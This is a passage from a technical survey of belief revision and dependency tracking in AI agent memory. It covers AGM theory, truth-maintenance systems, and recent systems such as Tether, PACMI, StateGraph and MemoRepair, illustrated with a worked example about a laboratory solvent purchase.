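If the technician had tested a mislabelled bottle, semi-revision would let the agent keep R1, R2 and R5 and reject the report. If the technician said that protocol P cannot use S's solvent and passed on a rumour that S has gone out of business, selective revision would let the agent accept the claim about the protocol and ignore the rumour.

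SAFE-Mem, the defence that limits how an assistant may use claims from web pages, treats the line about LockNest in a similar way but goes further. In selective revision, the part that the agent accepts normally follows from the original claim. SAFE-Mem replaces "the team approved LockNest" with "the page states that the team approved LockNest", which does not follow from it. A formal model of this would need to represent sources as well as facts.

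### What AGM leaves open for an agent

The biggest gap is that the postulates barely constrain how an agent ranks situations by plausibility. Aravanis describes a theorem by Katsuno and Mendelzon that a revision operation satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it always moves to the most plausible situations that fit the new information, under some ranking that puts the agent's current beliefs first. The theorem puts no other condition on the ranking, so an agent that ranked all other situations at random would still satisfy every postulate.

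Gärdenfors advised keeping laws of nature over single facts because laws explain more. By that standard, the agent should keep R2, the general rule, and give up R1. But a more useful belief is not necessarily more likely to be true. A general rule covers many cases and can be wrong in any of them, and the protocol's author may never have tested a solvent like S's.

Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, suggests that the criterion should depend on the kind of claim: recency for preferences, the number of supporting sources for facts, and a confidence score for inferences. Each criterion has a weakness, since a new claim may have poor evidence, several sources may be copies of one another, and a language model may assign confidence badly. It is also unclear how to combine the criteria when a preference conflicts with a fact. AGM can't help here because its belief sets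 don't include degrees of belief or the reliability of sources.

AGM also changes a belief set only when the agent receives an input, so R1 would stay in the set forever if nobody mentioned S again. To make records expire, a designer needs a separate rule that sets when R1 is too old and then triggers contraction by R1. AGM does not specify where an agent's beliefs are, either. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* observes that they may be spread across stored records, retrieved text, summaries and the model's parameters, so withdrawing a record may not remove the belief.

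Exact revision takes a lot of computation. A belief set is infinite, and even with a finite base the agent must work out what the records jointly imply. In propositional logic, known methods for this can take time that grows exponentially with the number of claims. Thirty independent yes-or-no claims already have more than a billion possible combinations of answers. Real systems therefore approximate the result or restrict what their records can express.

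### Kumiho's claim to satisfy the postulates

Kumiho, the memory system that Park describes, takes the second course. It stores each topic as an item with a series of unalterable versions, and a tag marks the current one. The tagged versions make up the agent's belief base. To revise a belief, the software adds a new version, links it to the old one and moves the tag. To contract by a claim, it removes the tag from every version that contains the claim or hides the whole item from ordinary searches. An operator can still find and restore the old versions.

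Park claims to prove all the basic revision postulates except Closure, which does not apply to a finite base. Park also claims two of Hansson's postulates for belief bases, Relevance and Core-Retainment. Both allow the agent to give up a belief only if that belief helped to imply the one it is withdrawing. Park argues for the supplementary AGM postulates without claiming a full proof. Park rejects Recovery so that adding a claim again does not bring back everything once stored with it.

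These results apply to a very simple language. Each belief is a triple of item, field and value, such as ⟨colour preference, summary, "warm tones"⟩, and the logic treats each triple as independent of the others. Park chose this language partly because Flouris and colleagues had proved in 2005 that some richer languages, including those behind the web standard OWL, cannot satisfy the AGM postulates. But Kumiho's language is too simple to express "at most one active preference per topic".

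Consistency then guarantees very little, because no two triples can contradict each other in this logic. A store with both "prefers warm tones" and "prefers cool tones" would count as consistent. The agent has to notice the conflict and tell Kumiho which item to change. The agent also chooses the wording, so it may save the same belief as two different triples. Extensionality does not cover that case, since it applies only after the agent has turned its beliefs into triples.

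Vacuity fails in Park's example of a user who preferred warm tones and now prefers cool ones. Kumiho sensibly adds the new preference and retires the old one, but the two triples are logically consistent, so Vacuity requires the agent to keep both. Kumiho could satisfy the postulate here only if its language could express that the two preferences conflict.

The proofs of Relevance and Core-Retainment have a gap as well. If one version contains both S's purity and S's telephone number, withdrawing the purity claim also removes the telephone number. Park concedes in the proof that a claim like the telephone number does not help to imply the withdrawn one, but treats being in the same version as enough of a connection. Hansson's postulates require the removed claim to help imply the withdrawn one. Storing one belief per item closes the gap, but Kumiho does not require agents to do this.

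Kumiho passed all 49 scenarios in Park's automated tests of the postulates. The tests check that the software performs its operations as specified, but none of those operations involves choosing between R1 and R2. If the technician's report leads the agent to withdraw R3, Kumiho looks for versions that contain R3. It leaves R1 and R2 in place, because neither contains R3 and the formal language does not represent what they imply together. A language model that later reads both can infer R3 again. Kumiho has no entrenchment ordering for choosing between R1 and R2, and it does not check at runtime what its records imply.

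Kumiho's links between items are more useful here than its postulates. In Park's example, the agent chose an earth-tone palette because the user liked warm tones, and recorded that the palette depended on this preference. When the preference changes to cool tones, the agent can query Kumiho for everything that depends on it, including the palette. The agent must then decide whether the palette still suits the user.

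## Truth-maintenance systems: keeping the reasons for each belief

In Kumiho, the agent decides which dependent beliefs to give up, whereas a truth-maintenance system automates that choice. The system records the reasons for each belief, and when a reason fails, it withdraws the beliefs that have no other support. Jon Doyle published the classic design in 1979, six years before the AGM paper.

The design splits a program into a problem solver, which draws inferences, and a truth-maintenance system, which works out what the program should still believe. The problem solver reports each inference to the truth-maintenance system. In an AI agent, the language model would be the problem solver. The truth-maintenance system treats each statement as a symbol and does not interpret its content, so it cannot detect a contradiction until the problem solver reports one. For this reason, *Reason Maintenance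 and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) rejects the common description of the system as keeping beliefs consistent.

### Nodes and justifications

Each statement has a *node*, which is *in* if the system accepts the statement and *out* if it does not. Out does not mean false, so if "S's solvent is pure enough" and "S's solvent is impure" are both out, the agent has no view on the solvent's purity.

A *justification* is a rule for accepting a node:

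⟨I | O → c⟩

It is *valid* when every node on the in-list, I, is in and every node on the out-list, O, is out. The node c is in if it has at least one valid justification. The purchasing agent's records could look like this:

| Node | Statement | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | S supplied a certificate of purity. | Empty | Empty |
| F | The certificate is forged. | No justification yet | No justification yet |
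| R1 | S's solvent is pure enough. | C | F |
| R2 | Protocol P can use any solvent that is pure enough. | Empty | Empty |
| R5 | Protocol P worked with S's solvent. | Empty | Empty |
| R3 | Protocol P can use S's solvent. | R1, R2 | Empty |
| R3 again | The same statement, with a second justification | R5 | Empty |
| B | The agent may buy S's solvent for protocol P. | R3 | Empty |

C, R2 and R5 are premises because their justifications have no conditions. F is out because it has no justification, so R1 is in, and so are R3 and B. Putting F on R1's out-list makes F an undercutting defeater, which can remove R1's support without bringing in "S's solvent is impure".

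### Relabelling after the forgery

When the agent learns of the forgery, the problem solver makes F a premise. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, turned Doyle's informal description of what happens next into pseudocode. The system uses only one justification at a time as R3's current support, so suppose it is the one from R1 and R2.

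1. The system collects every node whose label depends on F, directly or through other nodes. These are R1, R3 and B.
2. It sets those nodes and F to "unknown". C, R2 and R5 keep their labels.
3. It assigns every label that the settled nodes determine. F comes in, so R1 goes out. R3's first justification fails with R1, but R5 makes the second one valid, so R3 comes in and B follows.
4. If any labels are still unknown, the system chooses them, provisionally treating unknown nodes on out-lists as out. If a choice undermines an earlier one, it resets the affected nodes and tries again.

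Without R5, R3 would have had no valid justification left:

| Node | Before | After, with R5 | After, without R5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Out | In | In |
| R1 | In | Out | Out |
| R3 | In | In | Out |
| B | In | In | Out |

If S later shows that the certificate is genuine, the problem solver can delete the justification for F, and R1 comes back in. Doyle's original paper gave no procedure for deleting a justification, so Beck added one, which skips the relabelling if the deleted justification was not the current support for its node.

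### Beliefs that support one another

Suppose the laboratory never ran the test behind R5. The agent writes a summary based on R3, "S sells the quality of solvent that protocol P needs". Later, while tidying its records, it cites the summary as a second reason for R1. Now R1 supports R3, R3 supports the summary and the summary supports R1. When the forgery is discovered, a program that checked each belief separately would find a reason for each one and keep all three.

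Doyle's system rules this out by requiring *well-founded* support. It must be possible to order the accepted nodes so that each has a valid justification whose in-list nodes all come earlier. The relabelling procedure clears all three labels before it assigns any. R1's only remaining justification depends on the summary, whose label is now unknown, so the procedure labels R1 *out*, followed by R3 and the summary.

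Loops through out-lists can cause a different problem, which is that no labelling is consistent. Suppose the agent assumes that S has solvent in stock unless it believes S has sold out, and also believes that a rival buys everything S has in stock. If "in stock" is labelled in, "sold out" must be in too, which removes the reason for "in stock". If "in stock" is labelled out, "sold out" has no support, so "in stock" should be in. Beck shows that Doyle's algorithm can run forever on rules of this form.

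Even deciding whether an acceptable labelling exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Labelling is much easier when no justification has an out-list. According to Doyle, the time needed for an update then grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs.

### Tracing a contradiction back to its assumptions

The technician's written report says that protocol P cannot use S's solvent. Call this claim T. The agent accepts T because of the report, unless it believes M, that the technician tested the wrong bottle. The problem solver then declares that R3 and T contradict each other.

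Doyle's remedy is *dependency-directed backtracking*. The system follows the current justifications back from the contradiction until it reaches assumptions, meaning nodes whose current support has a non-empty out-list. Without R5, the assumptions are R1 and T. The system picks one and gives the node on its out-list a new justification. If it picks R1, F comes in because of C and T, so R1 and R3 go out and the contradiction disappears.

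The method saves work because it goes back only to choices that contributed to the contradiction. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) illustrates this with a puzzle that has three yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination takes 24 long calculations, and always undoing the latest choice takes 14. Recording dependencies and ordering the steps better would avoid eight of those 14.

In the solvent example, though, the outcome depends heavily on how someone entered the records. R2 was never a candidate for retraction, because it is a premise. To make it one, a designer would have to add an exception such as "unless the protocol contains a mistake". AGM leaves the choice between R1 and R2 to an entrenchment ordering, whereas here the choice depends on which records have out-lists. The agent also now believes that S's certificate is forged, although the technician found no evidence of forgery.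 A vaguer exception, such as "something is wrong with the certificate", would have avoided alleging forgery.

If R5 is in the store as a premise, R3 and the contradiction both stay in after R1 goes out. The only assumption left is T, so the system gives M a justification and T goes out. F's justification relied on T, so F goes out too and R1 comes back in. The agent ends up trusting the certificate and rejecting the technician's report. If T had also been a premise, the system would have had no assumption to defeat and would have left the contradiction in place.

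### Labels that list sets of assumptions

Doyle's system represents one set of beliefs at a time. To compare trusting the certificate with trusting the technician, an agent would have to relabel its beliefs for each case. Johan de Kleer's system avoids this by storing, with each node, every minimal set of assumptions that yields it. Each set is an *environment*, and the collection is the node's *label*. If R1, R2 and R5 are assumptions, then

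label(R3) = {{R1, R2}, {R5}}

R3 holds whenever the records the agent accepts include all the members of at least one environment. If the agent stops accepting R1 but keeps R2 and R5, R3 still holds, because {R5} is enough. If the agent keeps only R2, R3 no longer holds. The agent can test either case without changing a label. An assumption here is a decision to accept something, so dropping R1 does not commit the agent to saying that the solvent is impure.

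When the problem solver reports a new inference, the system takes one environment from the label of each premise, merges them, and does the same for every other combination. It then discards any result that contains a smaller one or a set already known to be inconsistent. In an example from de Kleer, the equation x + y = 1 has the label {{A, B}, {B, C, D}}, x = 1 has the label {{A, C}, {D, E}}, and the set {A, B, E} is inconsistent. Merging gives four candidates for y = 0:

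- {A, B, C} stays.
- {A, B, C, D} goes, because it contains {A, B, C}.
- {A, B, D, E} goes, because it contains {A, B, E}.
- {B, C, D, E} stays.

A *nogood* is a set of assumptions recorded as inconsistent. If the technician's claim T is another assumption, the conflict between T and R3 produces two nogoods, {R1, R2, T} and {R5, T}. These rule out five of the 16 possible combinations of the four assumptions. Three of the remaining combinations become inconsistent if any other assumption is added: {R1, R2, R5}, {R1, T} and {R2, T}. The agent can reject T, or accept it and give up R5 and either R1 or R2. The system lists these options without choosing one, and meanwhile the agent can keep drawing conclusions from T and from R5 separately.

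Circular reasoning causes no trouble in this system because an environment passed around a loop comes back either unchanged or larger, so it adds nothing to the label. Nogoods are hard to undo. If the agent records {R1} as a nogood and S later proves the certificate genuine, the system must restore everything it discarded, which could affect every label. So while a dispute is open, leaving R1 out of the accepted set is better than recording a nogood.

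The main drawback is the size of the labels. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments. Suppose an order needs ten solvents, and either a certificate or a separate test can establish the purity of each. The label for "this order is safe to use" must list every way of choosing one piece of evidence per solvent, which is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. With 20 solvents, it must list more than a million. Doyle's system would need only 21 justifications for the ten-solvent order, two for each solvent and one for the conclusion.

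De Kleer argues that the design is practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because small nogoods usually eliminate most combinations and cases that force exponential work are hard to construct. But the solvent order is a realistic case, and it has no nogoods. Its label grows because each claim has a second, independent source, as a careful laboratory would want. Later designers compressed the labels, which made queries slower. For an agent that only needs to decide on its next order, Doyle's single set of beliefs is usually enough. The longer labels are more useful when the agent has to compare several sides of a dispute.

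### Foundations and coherence

Doyle's system follows the *foundations* view, on which a rational agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason to. On the *coherence* view, of which AGM is the usual example, the agent may hold any belief that fits with its others, however the agent came by it, and should change as few beliefs as possible when it learns something new. The philosophers Gilbert Harman (1986) and Peter Gärdenfors (1990) argued for coherence and against keeping track of reasons.

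Harman pointed to experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed something and often kept a belief after its original evidence had been discredited. Under his principle of conservatism, a person is justified in continuing to accept something, even without remembering the reasons for it, unless there is a special reason to stop. Gärdenfors added that keeping track of all the sources takes more effort than it saves, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification and so most beliefs stay justified anyway.

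In reply, Doyle notes that a program can be useful without reasoning as people do, and that people may prefer one that reasons better. A foundations system can also imitate Harman's principle by giving each belief a justification with an empty in-list and "someone has directly challenged this belief" on the out-list. The belief then stays in until someone challenges it.

Doyle observes that Gärdenfors never compared how much computation the two approaches require. Even if an entrenchment ordering never changes, using it to revise beliefs can take time that grows exponentially with the number of basic beliefs. If the ordering also has to reflect the agent's reasons, it must change whenever they do, and updating it should take about as much computation as updating the reasons themselves. Reasons are also easier to supply. An agent that infers R3 from R1 and R2 can simply record that inference,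 whereas an entrenchment ordering would require it to rank R3 against everything else it believes.

Gärdenfors also argued that an entrenchment ordering already contains the reasons for beliefs. Suppose you believe that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and you then give up the belief about rain. If "rain or no hat" is more entrenched than "rain or hat", you also give up the belief about the hat, which suggests that rain was your reason for it. Gärdenfors discussed Wolfgang Spohn's general definition, under which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second.

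As Doyle points out, this definition fails when a belief has two independent reasons, as R3 does. R3 still holds without R1 because of R5, and without R5 because of R1 and R2. So by Spohn's definition neither R1 nor R5 is a reason for R3, although both are. An agent that relied on the definition would miss the links it needs when the certificate turns out to be forged.

Doyle concludes that the two views differ less in practice than in theory. Both call for as little change as possible, and a system can record reasons without dropping every belief that lacks one. Almeida and Casals think designers can still learn from the older programs, because programmers had to make them run step by step on limited computers, while AGM includes little about data structures or algorithms.

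### When the agent has thrown away its reasons

Suppose that, at the end of a task, the purchasing agent saves only R3 and discards its notes on the certificate, the protocol and the test. Months later, it learns that the certificate was forged.

A strict foundations system would have dropped R3 as soon as the notes were gone, along with nearly everything else the agent had summarized. The agent could prevent this by making R3 a premise, but then news of the forgery would have no effect on it. A coherence system would keep R3 because nothing contradicts it. That is right if the laboratory ran the test but wrong if the certificate was the only evidence, and the agent no longer knows which is true. Doyle's imitation of Harman's principle has the same weakness, because the forgery does not directly challenge R3.

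So the dispute matters less here than the decision to discard the reasons. Harman's principle is sensible advice for someone who has already forgotten them, but software doesn't have to forget them. The agent could delete the text of its notes and keep only a short line with R3, such as "certificate 14 and protocol P, or test 5". This takes little space, so Gärdenfors's argument about the burden of keeping reasons is weaker for an agent than for a person. His assumption that justifications seldom fail is also less safe for an agent that copies claims from web pages.

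If the reasons for a summary have already been lost, the agent can use a rough substitute and link the summary to every document it read during the task. Most of those documents will be irrelevant to the summary, so if one turns out to be forged, the agent should check the summary before withdrawing it.

### Degrees of trust, age and ordinary text

Labels of in and out leave no room for degrees of trust. One weak justification puts a node in just as firmly as ten strong ones, so a rumour that S's solvent works would support R3 as well as the laboratory's own test does. De Kleer's labels are a good starting point for adding probabilities, and de Kleer and Williams (1987) did so for diagnosing faults in devices. Suppose R1 has a 90% chance of being right, R2 95% and R5 80%, all independently. The argument from R1 and R2 then has an 85.5% chance of having true premises, and the chance that at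 least one of the two arguments for R3 does is

1 − (1 − 0.855)(1 − 0.8) = 97.1%

After the forgery, only the test is left, and the figure is 80%. The calculation would overstate the support if the arguments shared a weakness, for example if the supplier had specially prepared both the certified sample and the bottle the laboratory tested.

The systems don't track how old a belief is either. A label changes only when the problem solver reports something, so a certificate supports R1 as fully after three years as on the first day. A designer can add "the certificate is out of date" to R1's out-list and have a clock make that node a premise when the lifetime ends. R1 then goes out, and so does R3 if nothing else supports it, even if the agent inferred R3 only yesterday. But someone has to anticipate each exception. For example, the system will miss the effect of the factory's move unless R1's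 justification and the one from R5 to R3 both list the move as an exception.

The hardest problem is applying either design to ordinary text. Both rely on the problem solver to report every inference and to use the same node for the same statement. As with Kumiho's triples, two wordings of one claim may become two nodes, and withdrawing one would leave the other in. Notes also tend to leave out premises that seemed obvious. If the agent fails to record that R3 relied on R1, R3 will stay in after the forgery is discovered, with nothing to support it. If it fails to record the link from R5, it will withdraw a conclusion that the laboratory has good reason to keep.

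## Carrying a withdrawal through to the conclusions that rest on it

An agent usually learns what a claim depends on from one ordinary message and learns that this support has failed from another, which may arrive months later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, give the example of an assistant that publishes software. In session 1, a user pastes in a build log. According to the log, the library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which is signed with the key onyx v4. All three pass the assistant's checks, and it saves the verdicts. In session 23, the user mentions a security advisory that revokes onyx v4. In session 29, the user asks the assistant to publish grouse v2. Its memory still contains "Library grouse v2 passed verification", which was true in session 1 but is now false, because a library passes only if everything it relies on also passes.

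The advisory names the key and the request names the library, so a search based on either is unlikely to find the other. Stores such as Graphiti, which retire old facts when new ones contradict them, have the same problem, because "onyx v4 is revoked" does not contradict "grouse v2 passed". Wang and colleagues call this the *non-locality of invalidation*, meaning that a failure discovered in one place matters in another, often several links away.

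The problem also occurs outside software. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems with questions such as how many of an employee's business trips went abroad. If she cancels a hotel in a foreign city and books one in her own country, the answer drops from three to two, although the message about the booking doesn't include the count. The systems updated 82.4% of answers when a new message stated the change, but only 41.1% when they had to infer it from other facts.

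### Why a better reader cannot solve the problem

Imagine two stores that are identical except that one records the revocation of onyx v4. If a request to publish grouse v2 retrieves the same records from both, and none of them concerns the key, the agent has no basis for deciding differently. If it decides the same way in both cases, it will either publish unsafely when the key has failed or refuse wrongly when it has not. To be right in both, it must check the library again, which the saved verdict was meant to make unnecessary. This is the *locality* observation of Wang and colleagues, and it holds however capable the model is.

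In the experiments, an agent with an ordinary memory of facts often relied on outdated passing verdicts without checking them. When the retrieved records did not mention the failed item, the agent published 645 of 657 objects with a failure upstream. When they did mention it, the agent still published 199 of 318, because it had to piece together the chain of dependencies from fragments. It helped to show the entire store to both the model that wrote the records and the agent that read them, but the agent still published 25% of these objects.

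The links are much easier to find when a belief is first recorded. The build log was in the same conversation when the assistant recorded that grouse v2 had passed.

### How Tether withdraws a verdict

Tether, the October 2026 system that Wang and colleagues propose, saves the links at that moment and uses them later:

1. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and about ten related records, then saves new facts and verdicts. Each verdict concerns one exact version and is "true", "false" or "null", meaning unsettled. The model may record a pass only if the verification tool returned one.
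2. With each verdict, the model lists the exact versions that the verdict rests on. The entry for grouse v2 lists aspen v3, and the entry for aspen v3 lists onyx v4.
3. When the advisory arrives, the model marks onyx v4 as failed. It does not need to know that grouse v2 exists.
4. Before the agent handles a request, a program follows the links through the whole store. It withdraws a passing verdict if anything upstream has failed or is unsettled, or if the store mentions a newer version of anything upstream.
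5. The agent sees each withdrawn verdict as "null" and can run the check again.

The search in step 4 takes a fraction of a millisecond and needs no language model. The agent sees the same fields as before, and never the links, but some verdicts have changed from "true" to "null".

Labelling many of these verdicts "false" would be wrong, because a newer version of a model does not make the old one faulty, and a library built on the old one may still pass. Tether also leaves the stored verdict unchanged and repeats the search at every request, so a verdict counts as a pass again once all its support is back in order.

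### The Fallout benchmark

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built Fallout, which generates long histories of versioned objects in software, research and manufacturing. A simulated user, given no information about what the experiment was testing, wrote the messages. Each failure came at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermined. The agent could request a check that returned "passes" or "does not pass" without a reason. Its instructions were to reuse what was already established in its memory, run few checks and never publish a failing object.

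The main test had 60 simulated worlds and 720 requests, covering 2,903 decisions on whether to publish an object. The middle column counts only failing objects whose problem lay upstream.

| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
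| Plain facts, with all verdicts flushed after a failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The plain memory used the same writing model, search and instructions as Tether, so the links account for the difference in error rate between 62% and 0.3%. The plain memory's error rate rose with distance from the failure, from 55% one link below it to 71% at three or more. Tether needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything, because it accepted most verdicts unaffected by a failure without checking them.

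A-Mem, which links notes on related topics, and Graphiti look fairly safe in the table mainly because the agent rarely trusted them and checked most objects even before anything had failed. In a later version of the test, the agent had to publish anything its memory showed as passing. The agent then published 37% of the failing objects with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% with Tether.

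Flushing is a strong alternative to Tether because it needs no links. After any failure, it treats every earlier verdict as unsettled. It was as safe as Tether on upstream failures but used 32% more checks, nearly all of them on unaffected objects. The failures in Fallout also come late and close together, which favors flushing. In a store where something fails every week, flushing would mean checking almost everything.

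Lin and colleagues calculate the loss from withdrawing too much, using their example of a release that needs a finished implementation and a valid audit receipt. Suppose the agent knows the state of both, and then learns that the receipt is no longer valid. If it keeps its old plan, it loses 1/4 on average. If it withdraws only its belief about the receipt, it loses nothing. If it resets both beliefs, it loses 1/8, because half the time it will redo an implementation that was already finished.

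Tether's designers also tried saving the withdrawals in the store instead of recomputing them, and the share of failing objects published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. Models that wrote later records found "null" verdicts that no conversation explained and changed 53 of them back to "true".

### When links or failures go unrecorded

In the main test, users stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check. Real users don't always do this, so Wang and colleagues also ran a 20-world version in which some dependencies came up in a separate session.

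| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Failing objects published |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| Earlier | 84% | 9.4% |
| Later | 66% | 22.1% |

When the dependency came first, the writing model recorded the link whenever its search found the earlier statement, and only then. When the dependency came later, the model had to return to a verdict it had already saved. It failed to add 74 of 236 links even with that verdict in view. Its instructions were to update a record when the record's standing changed, and a new dependency doesn't obviously change a record's standing.

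Nearly all the errors came from missing links. When the chain to the failure was complete, the agent published 1 of 370 failing objects, compared with 40 of 81 when a link was missing. With flushing, the agent published none of the 451, but it made 0.85 checks per object, compared with 0.60 with Tether. Flushing is therefore safer if users often mention dependencies separately. Wang and colleagues advise verifying everything when even one mistake would be unacceptable.

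Tether's results also depend on the model that writes the records. With Qwen3.5-27B as both writer and agent, it published 11% of the objects that had a failure upstream, and with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B it published 30%. Plain fact memory did far worse with the same models (84% and 78%). About half of the 35B model's errors came from missing links. In the rest, the model had never recorded the failure, so even a complete set of links would not have helped. It missed 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, compared with 1.7% for gpt-6-luna, the model in the main test.

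A long chain is more fragile than a short one. If each link goes missing with probability p, the chance that a chain of d links is broken is

1 − (1 − p)^d

When p is 10%, this is 10% for one link and 27% for three. Deleting 5%, 10% and 20% of Tether's links at random raised the share of failing objects published to 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2%.

False links did less damage. Adding one for every five real links left the error rate at 0.2 to 0.3%, though checks per unaffected object rose from 0.15 to 0.30. When it is unclear whether one thing depends on another, the model should therefore usually record the link, as long as the agent has capacity for the extra checks. If the number of checks is tightly limited, a false link can make the agent hold back a sound object.

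Tether's rule about newer versions can withdraw correct verdicts even when every link is right. It withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct. Rechecking a verdict doesn't solve this, because the newer version is still on record at the next request and the program withdraws the verdict again. An organization that keeps several sound versions of a library in use would have correct verdicts withdrawn repeatedly.

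The same rule helped in a replay of 24 real security advisories for the programming language Go. When users forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, the agent published 62% of the affected downstream objects with plain memory and none with Tether. When users mentioned an advisory in passing, it gave only a range of version numbers, and the writing model usually failed to mark the affected versions. With Tether, the agent still published none of the downstream objects, but only because the store listed a newer, repaired version. Without the newer-version rule, the agent would have published 54% of them. With either memory, the agent also published about two-thirds of the versions that these advisories named directly.

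### Unsettled, historical or replaced

Tether's "null" suits an agent that can run a check. Other questions need finer labels, and PACMI, a system that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PACMI*, has four:

| State | Use |
|---|---|
| Active | The agent may rely on the record now. |
| Needs verification | Something the record rests on has changed, so it ranks lower in searches. |
| Historical only | The record is mainly for questions about the past. |
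| Superseded | New evidence has replaced the record. |

The label depends on the kind of link. In a hotel-booking example, one memory supports a claim and a decision uses the claim. When the agent learns that the hotel has sold out, PACMI marks the memory as superseded, the claim as needing verification and the decision as historical only. The text of all three stays in the store, which helps answer questions about the past. PACMI answered all such questions correctly, while a system that rewrote old memories in place scored 42%.

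On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best rival, modelled on A-Mem, made 29. Following the links contributed little to this, since PACMI made only 11 errors without that step, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing the check for outdated assumptions in the question reduced accuracy much more, from 99% to 83%. Each case had only six old memories, and the new evidence reached the model for nearly every question, so the model could often infer the consequences without following the links. Following the links might help more in larger stores, but this test didn't measure that.

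Annotators also supplied all the dependency links, so PACMI never had to find them in text, the step that Tether had most trouble with. Every case had the same two-link chain, in which both later records were affected, so the benchmark could not show whether PACMI withdraws conclusions that should have survived.

### Conclusions that have another reason to stand

R3 (protocol P can use S's solvent) is one such conclusion because of the direct test in R5. Tether keeps a single list of premises for each verdict and treats every premise on it as necessary. If the purchasing agent listed R1, R2 and R5, the forged certificate would unsettle R3 even though the test was still good.

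Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* with a method they call dependency-aware state revision. Their system, StateGraph, finds possible links between claims in an agent's history. For each link, it asks a language model whether the second claim would still hold if the first no longer did and everything else stayed the same. The link is *strict* if the second claim would fail. It is *weak* if the first claim gives the second some support but the second would not clearly fail without it. If the two claims merely share a topic, there is no link.

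When a premise fails, StateGraph withdraws a conclusion only if the link between them is strict and the conclusion has no independent support left. If the link is weak and there is no other support, it marks the conclusion as uncertain. Only withdrawals along strict links spread to further conclusions. If R5 were available when the system labelled the link from R1 to R3, the link would be weak, and R3 would stand despite the forgery. If the laboratory ran the test after the system had labelled the link strict, the system could still find R5 by searching again for other support.

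StateGraph's lead over CUPMem grew as conclusions got further from the withdrawn claim. The November 2026 paper gives scores out of 100 that combine the share of withdrawals that were right with the share of necessary withdrawals the system made. StateGraph scored 82.7 to CUPMem's 75.8 for conclusions one link away, and 75.1 to 49.1 for those three or more links away. StateGraph withdrew 5.2% of the claims that should have stayed. That figure rose to 19% without the "would it still hold?" question and 21% without the search for other support.

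These results are preliminary. The researchers wrote the 50 test cases themselves, ran no significance tests and did not record how many times they ran each system. The first search found only 62.5% of the true links. The same model proposes the links, judges them and looks for other support, so one misunderstanding can affect all three steps.

People find these judgements hard too. Two annotators agreed only moderately on the type of dependency (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In *RECON* (2026), a benchmark with chains of six to nine links on average, human reviewers called 13% of the questions they examined ambiguous. Most of these questions were about hypothetical changes or how an invalid claim affects later conclusions.

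### Repairing what depended on a withdrawn claim

Withdrawing a conclusion removes support for whatever depends on it, which may include actions the agent has already taken. When an agent revokes a belief, MemTX, a system by Li and colleagues that separates saving a record from committing to it as a belief, also revokes the beliefs derived from it. It takes summaries and profiles out of use until the agent can rebuild them from sources that are still valid. It logs reversible actions for reversal and irreversible ones as damage already done. If the belief that order 841 qualifies for a refund proves false after the refund has gone out, MemTX can only flag the payment. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that reruns the affected steps, except those with independent support, but it cannot undo irreversible actions either.

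Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million states of a simplified version of MemTX and found none in which a committed belief rested on a revoked one. But this guarantee covers only links that the agent declares. In one set of tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every system failed every case with every model, and even GPT-5.5 didn't declare where the summary came from.

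*TRACE* compares methods on changes that nobody had linked to the older claims they undermined. With a Qwen model, a rebuilt version of MemTX scored 30%, about the same as ordinary storage (28%). TRACE, which looks for these links when an agent returns to a task, scored 52% but used about 2.3 times as many tokens as either of the other two.

When a source is changed or withdrawn, MemoRepair (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws every record that depends on it before repairing any. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, and returns a record to use only if the new version passes validation and everything it depends on has also been through repair. This prevents anyone from acting on a stale record in the meantime, but it also makes sound conclusions unavailable. Existing memory systems left 70 to 94% of the affected records in use after a change, while MemoRepair left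 none. In a test with software tools, it returned between 22% and 45% of the repairable records to use. Attempting every possible repair returned only slightly more and used at least 50% more resources.

MemoRepair achieved this with a complete set of links. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected records stayed in use, and removing 5% raised that to 61.8%. The formula for broken chains gives almost the same percentages for chains of 19 links, which are far longer than those in Fallout. An agent that builds summaries from other summaries could create chains that long.

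Rebuilding can also go wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, tested values that an assistant works out from a user's records, such as a list of "important contacts" defined as people the user has met often enough in recent weeks. If the assistant misses a share m of the changes, its accuracy on changed values is

(1 − m)r + ma

Here r is the model's accuracy on values it recalculates, and a is its accuracy on the rest. Catching every change instead of none therefore improves accuracy by r − a, which is nothing if the model recalculates badly. After a user changed such definitions, a memory that missed every change gave correct answers for 7.5% of the affected values, while one that caught nearly every change and had a small Qwen model recalculate gave correct answers for 6.7%. Programs that the model wrote to do the calculation closed most of the gap to exact results, and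 a Claude model that could see all the relevant records came close to exact results without such programs. Tether avoids this problem because its agent gets a new verdict from the verification tool instead of deriving one.

The contact list can also become outdated when a new meeting makes someone else important, even if none of the meeting records the assistant cited have changed. Xu and colleagues found that links built from citations missed such additions. Linking the list to the whole calendar would catch them, but in their tests, links that broad also triggered recalculation of more than 99% of the values that had not changed.

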